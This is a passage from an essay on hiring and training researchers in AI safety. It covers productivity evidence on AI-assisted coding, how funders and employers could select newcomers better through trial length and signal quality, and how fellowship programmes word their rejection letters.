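In programming, which is closer to much AI safety work, the evidence suggests the opposite. *Who is using AI to code?* examined more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 software developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. The estimated gain covers the period up to the end of 2024. AI systems have since become much better at programming, so beginners may benefit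 more now, but the MATS interviews suggest that experience still helped a year later.

These findings fit together if AI mainly removes obstacles such as writing in a foreign language, while people still need experience to judge what it produces. AI would then make the number of papers per researcher more equal, but could leave impact as unequal as before or make it more so. The evidence on citations doesn't clearly favour senior or junior scientists. In *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026), senior scientists gained more from citing any AI research at all, while junior scientists gained more from citing a lot of it.

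AI could also lead scientists to work on the same topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. If AI safety follows the same pattern, another researcher on a popular topic will add less, and one on a neglected problem may add more.

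### What follows for funders, employers and newcomers?

A funder can gain a lot by choosing newcomers better, even if the number of places stays the same. In the 90/10 field, raising the signal's correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the 60 newcomers worth about 117 more units, an increase nearly twice what 60 random newcomers would add. In the 50/10 field, the same improvement adds about 46 units. In either field, if supervisors are scarce, paying for managers or bringing in experienced people from other fields may do more good than another fellowship for beginners.

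Some hiring managers told MATS that three-month fellowships are too short to show who can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Suppose an employer with 60 jobs could either watch 120 people for three months, with a correlation of 0.6, or 540 people for four weeks, with a correlation of 0.4. In a 90/10 field, the people it hired would average 1.9 units after the long trials and 3.8 after the short ones. In a 50/10 field, they would average 1.6 and 2.2. The short trials give better results in both cases because the employer has many more people to choose from, although each candidate would do less research during the trial.

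References from trusted colleagues may be the most accurate signal an employer has, but relying on them excludes people whom nobody in the field has worked with. A small paid project could let such people show what they can do.

Someone choosing a career should compare what they would add to AI safety with what they would add elsewhere. A person who has tried research and found it a poor fit might add more as a manager, a grantmaker or an auditor. Anyone who plans to spend years learning to run routine experiments should consider whether AI will soon do that work.

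One rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is outside the top tenth. In a 90/10 pool, the fellowship in the earlier example, which accepts 3 percent of applicants, would reject about 87 percent of those who belong in the top tenth. For someone who began with a 10 percent chance of being in that group, a rejection lowers the chance only to 9 percent. Several rejections are stronger evidence, but less so if the fellowships all look for the same things.

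Organisations can do damage by discouraging people who would make good researchers. When the field chose 60 of 600 applicants in the earlier example, the next 60, who narrowly missed a place, had an expected output of 1.7 units each in the 90/10 field and 1.6 in the milder one. In both cases, they were likely to be more productive on average than the researchers already in the field.

Yet many programmes send them the same rejection letter as everyone else, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares letters from more than 20 organisations. Some people give up on AI safety after such a letter, and others are told to take an introductory course they have already finished. A few programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter, and the Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected applicants that they came close.
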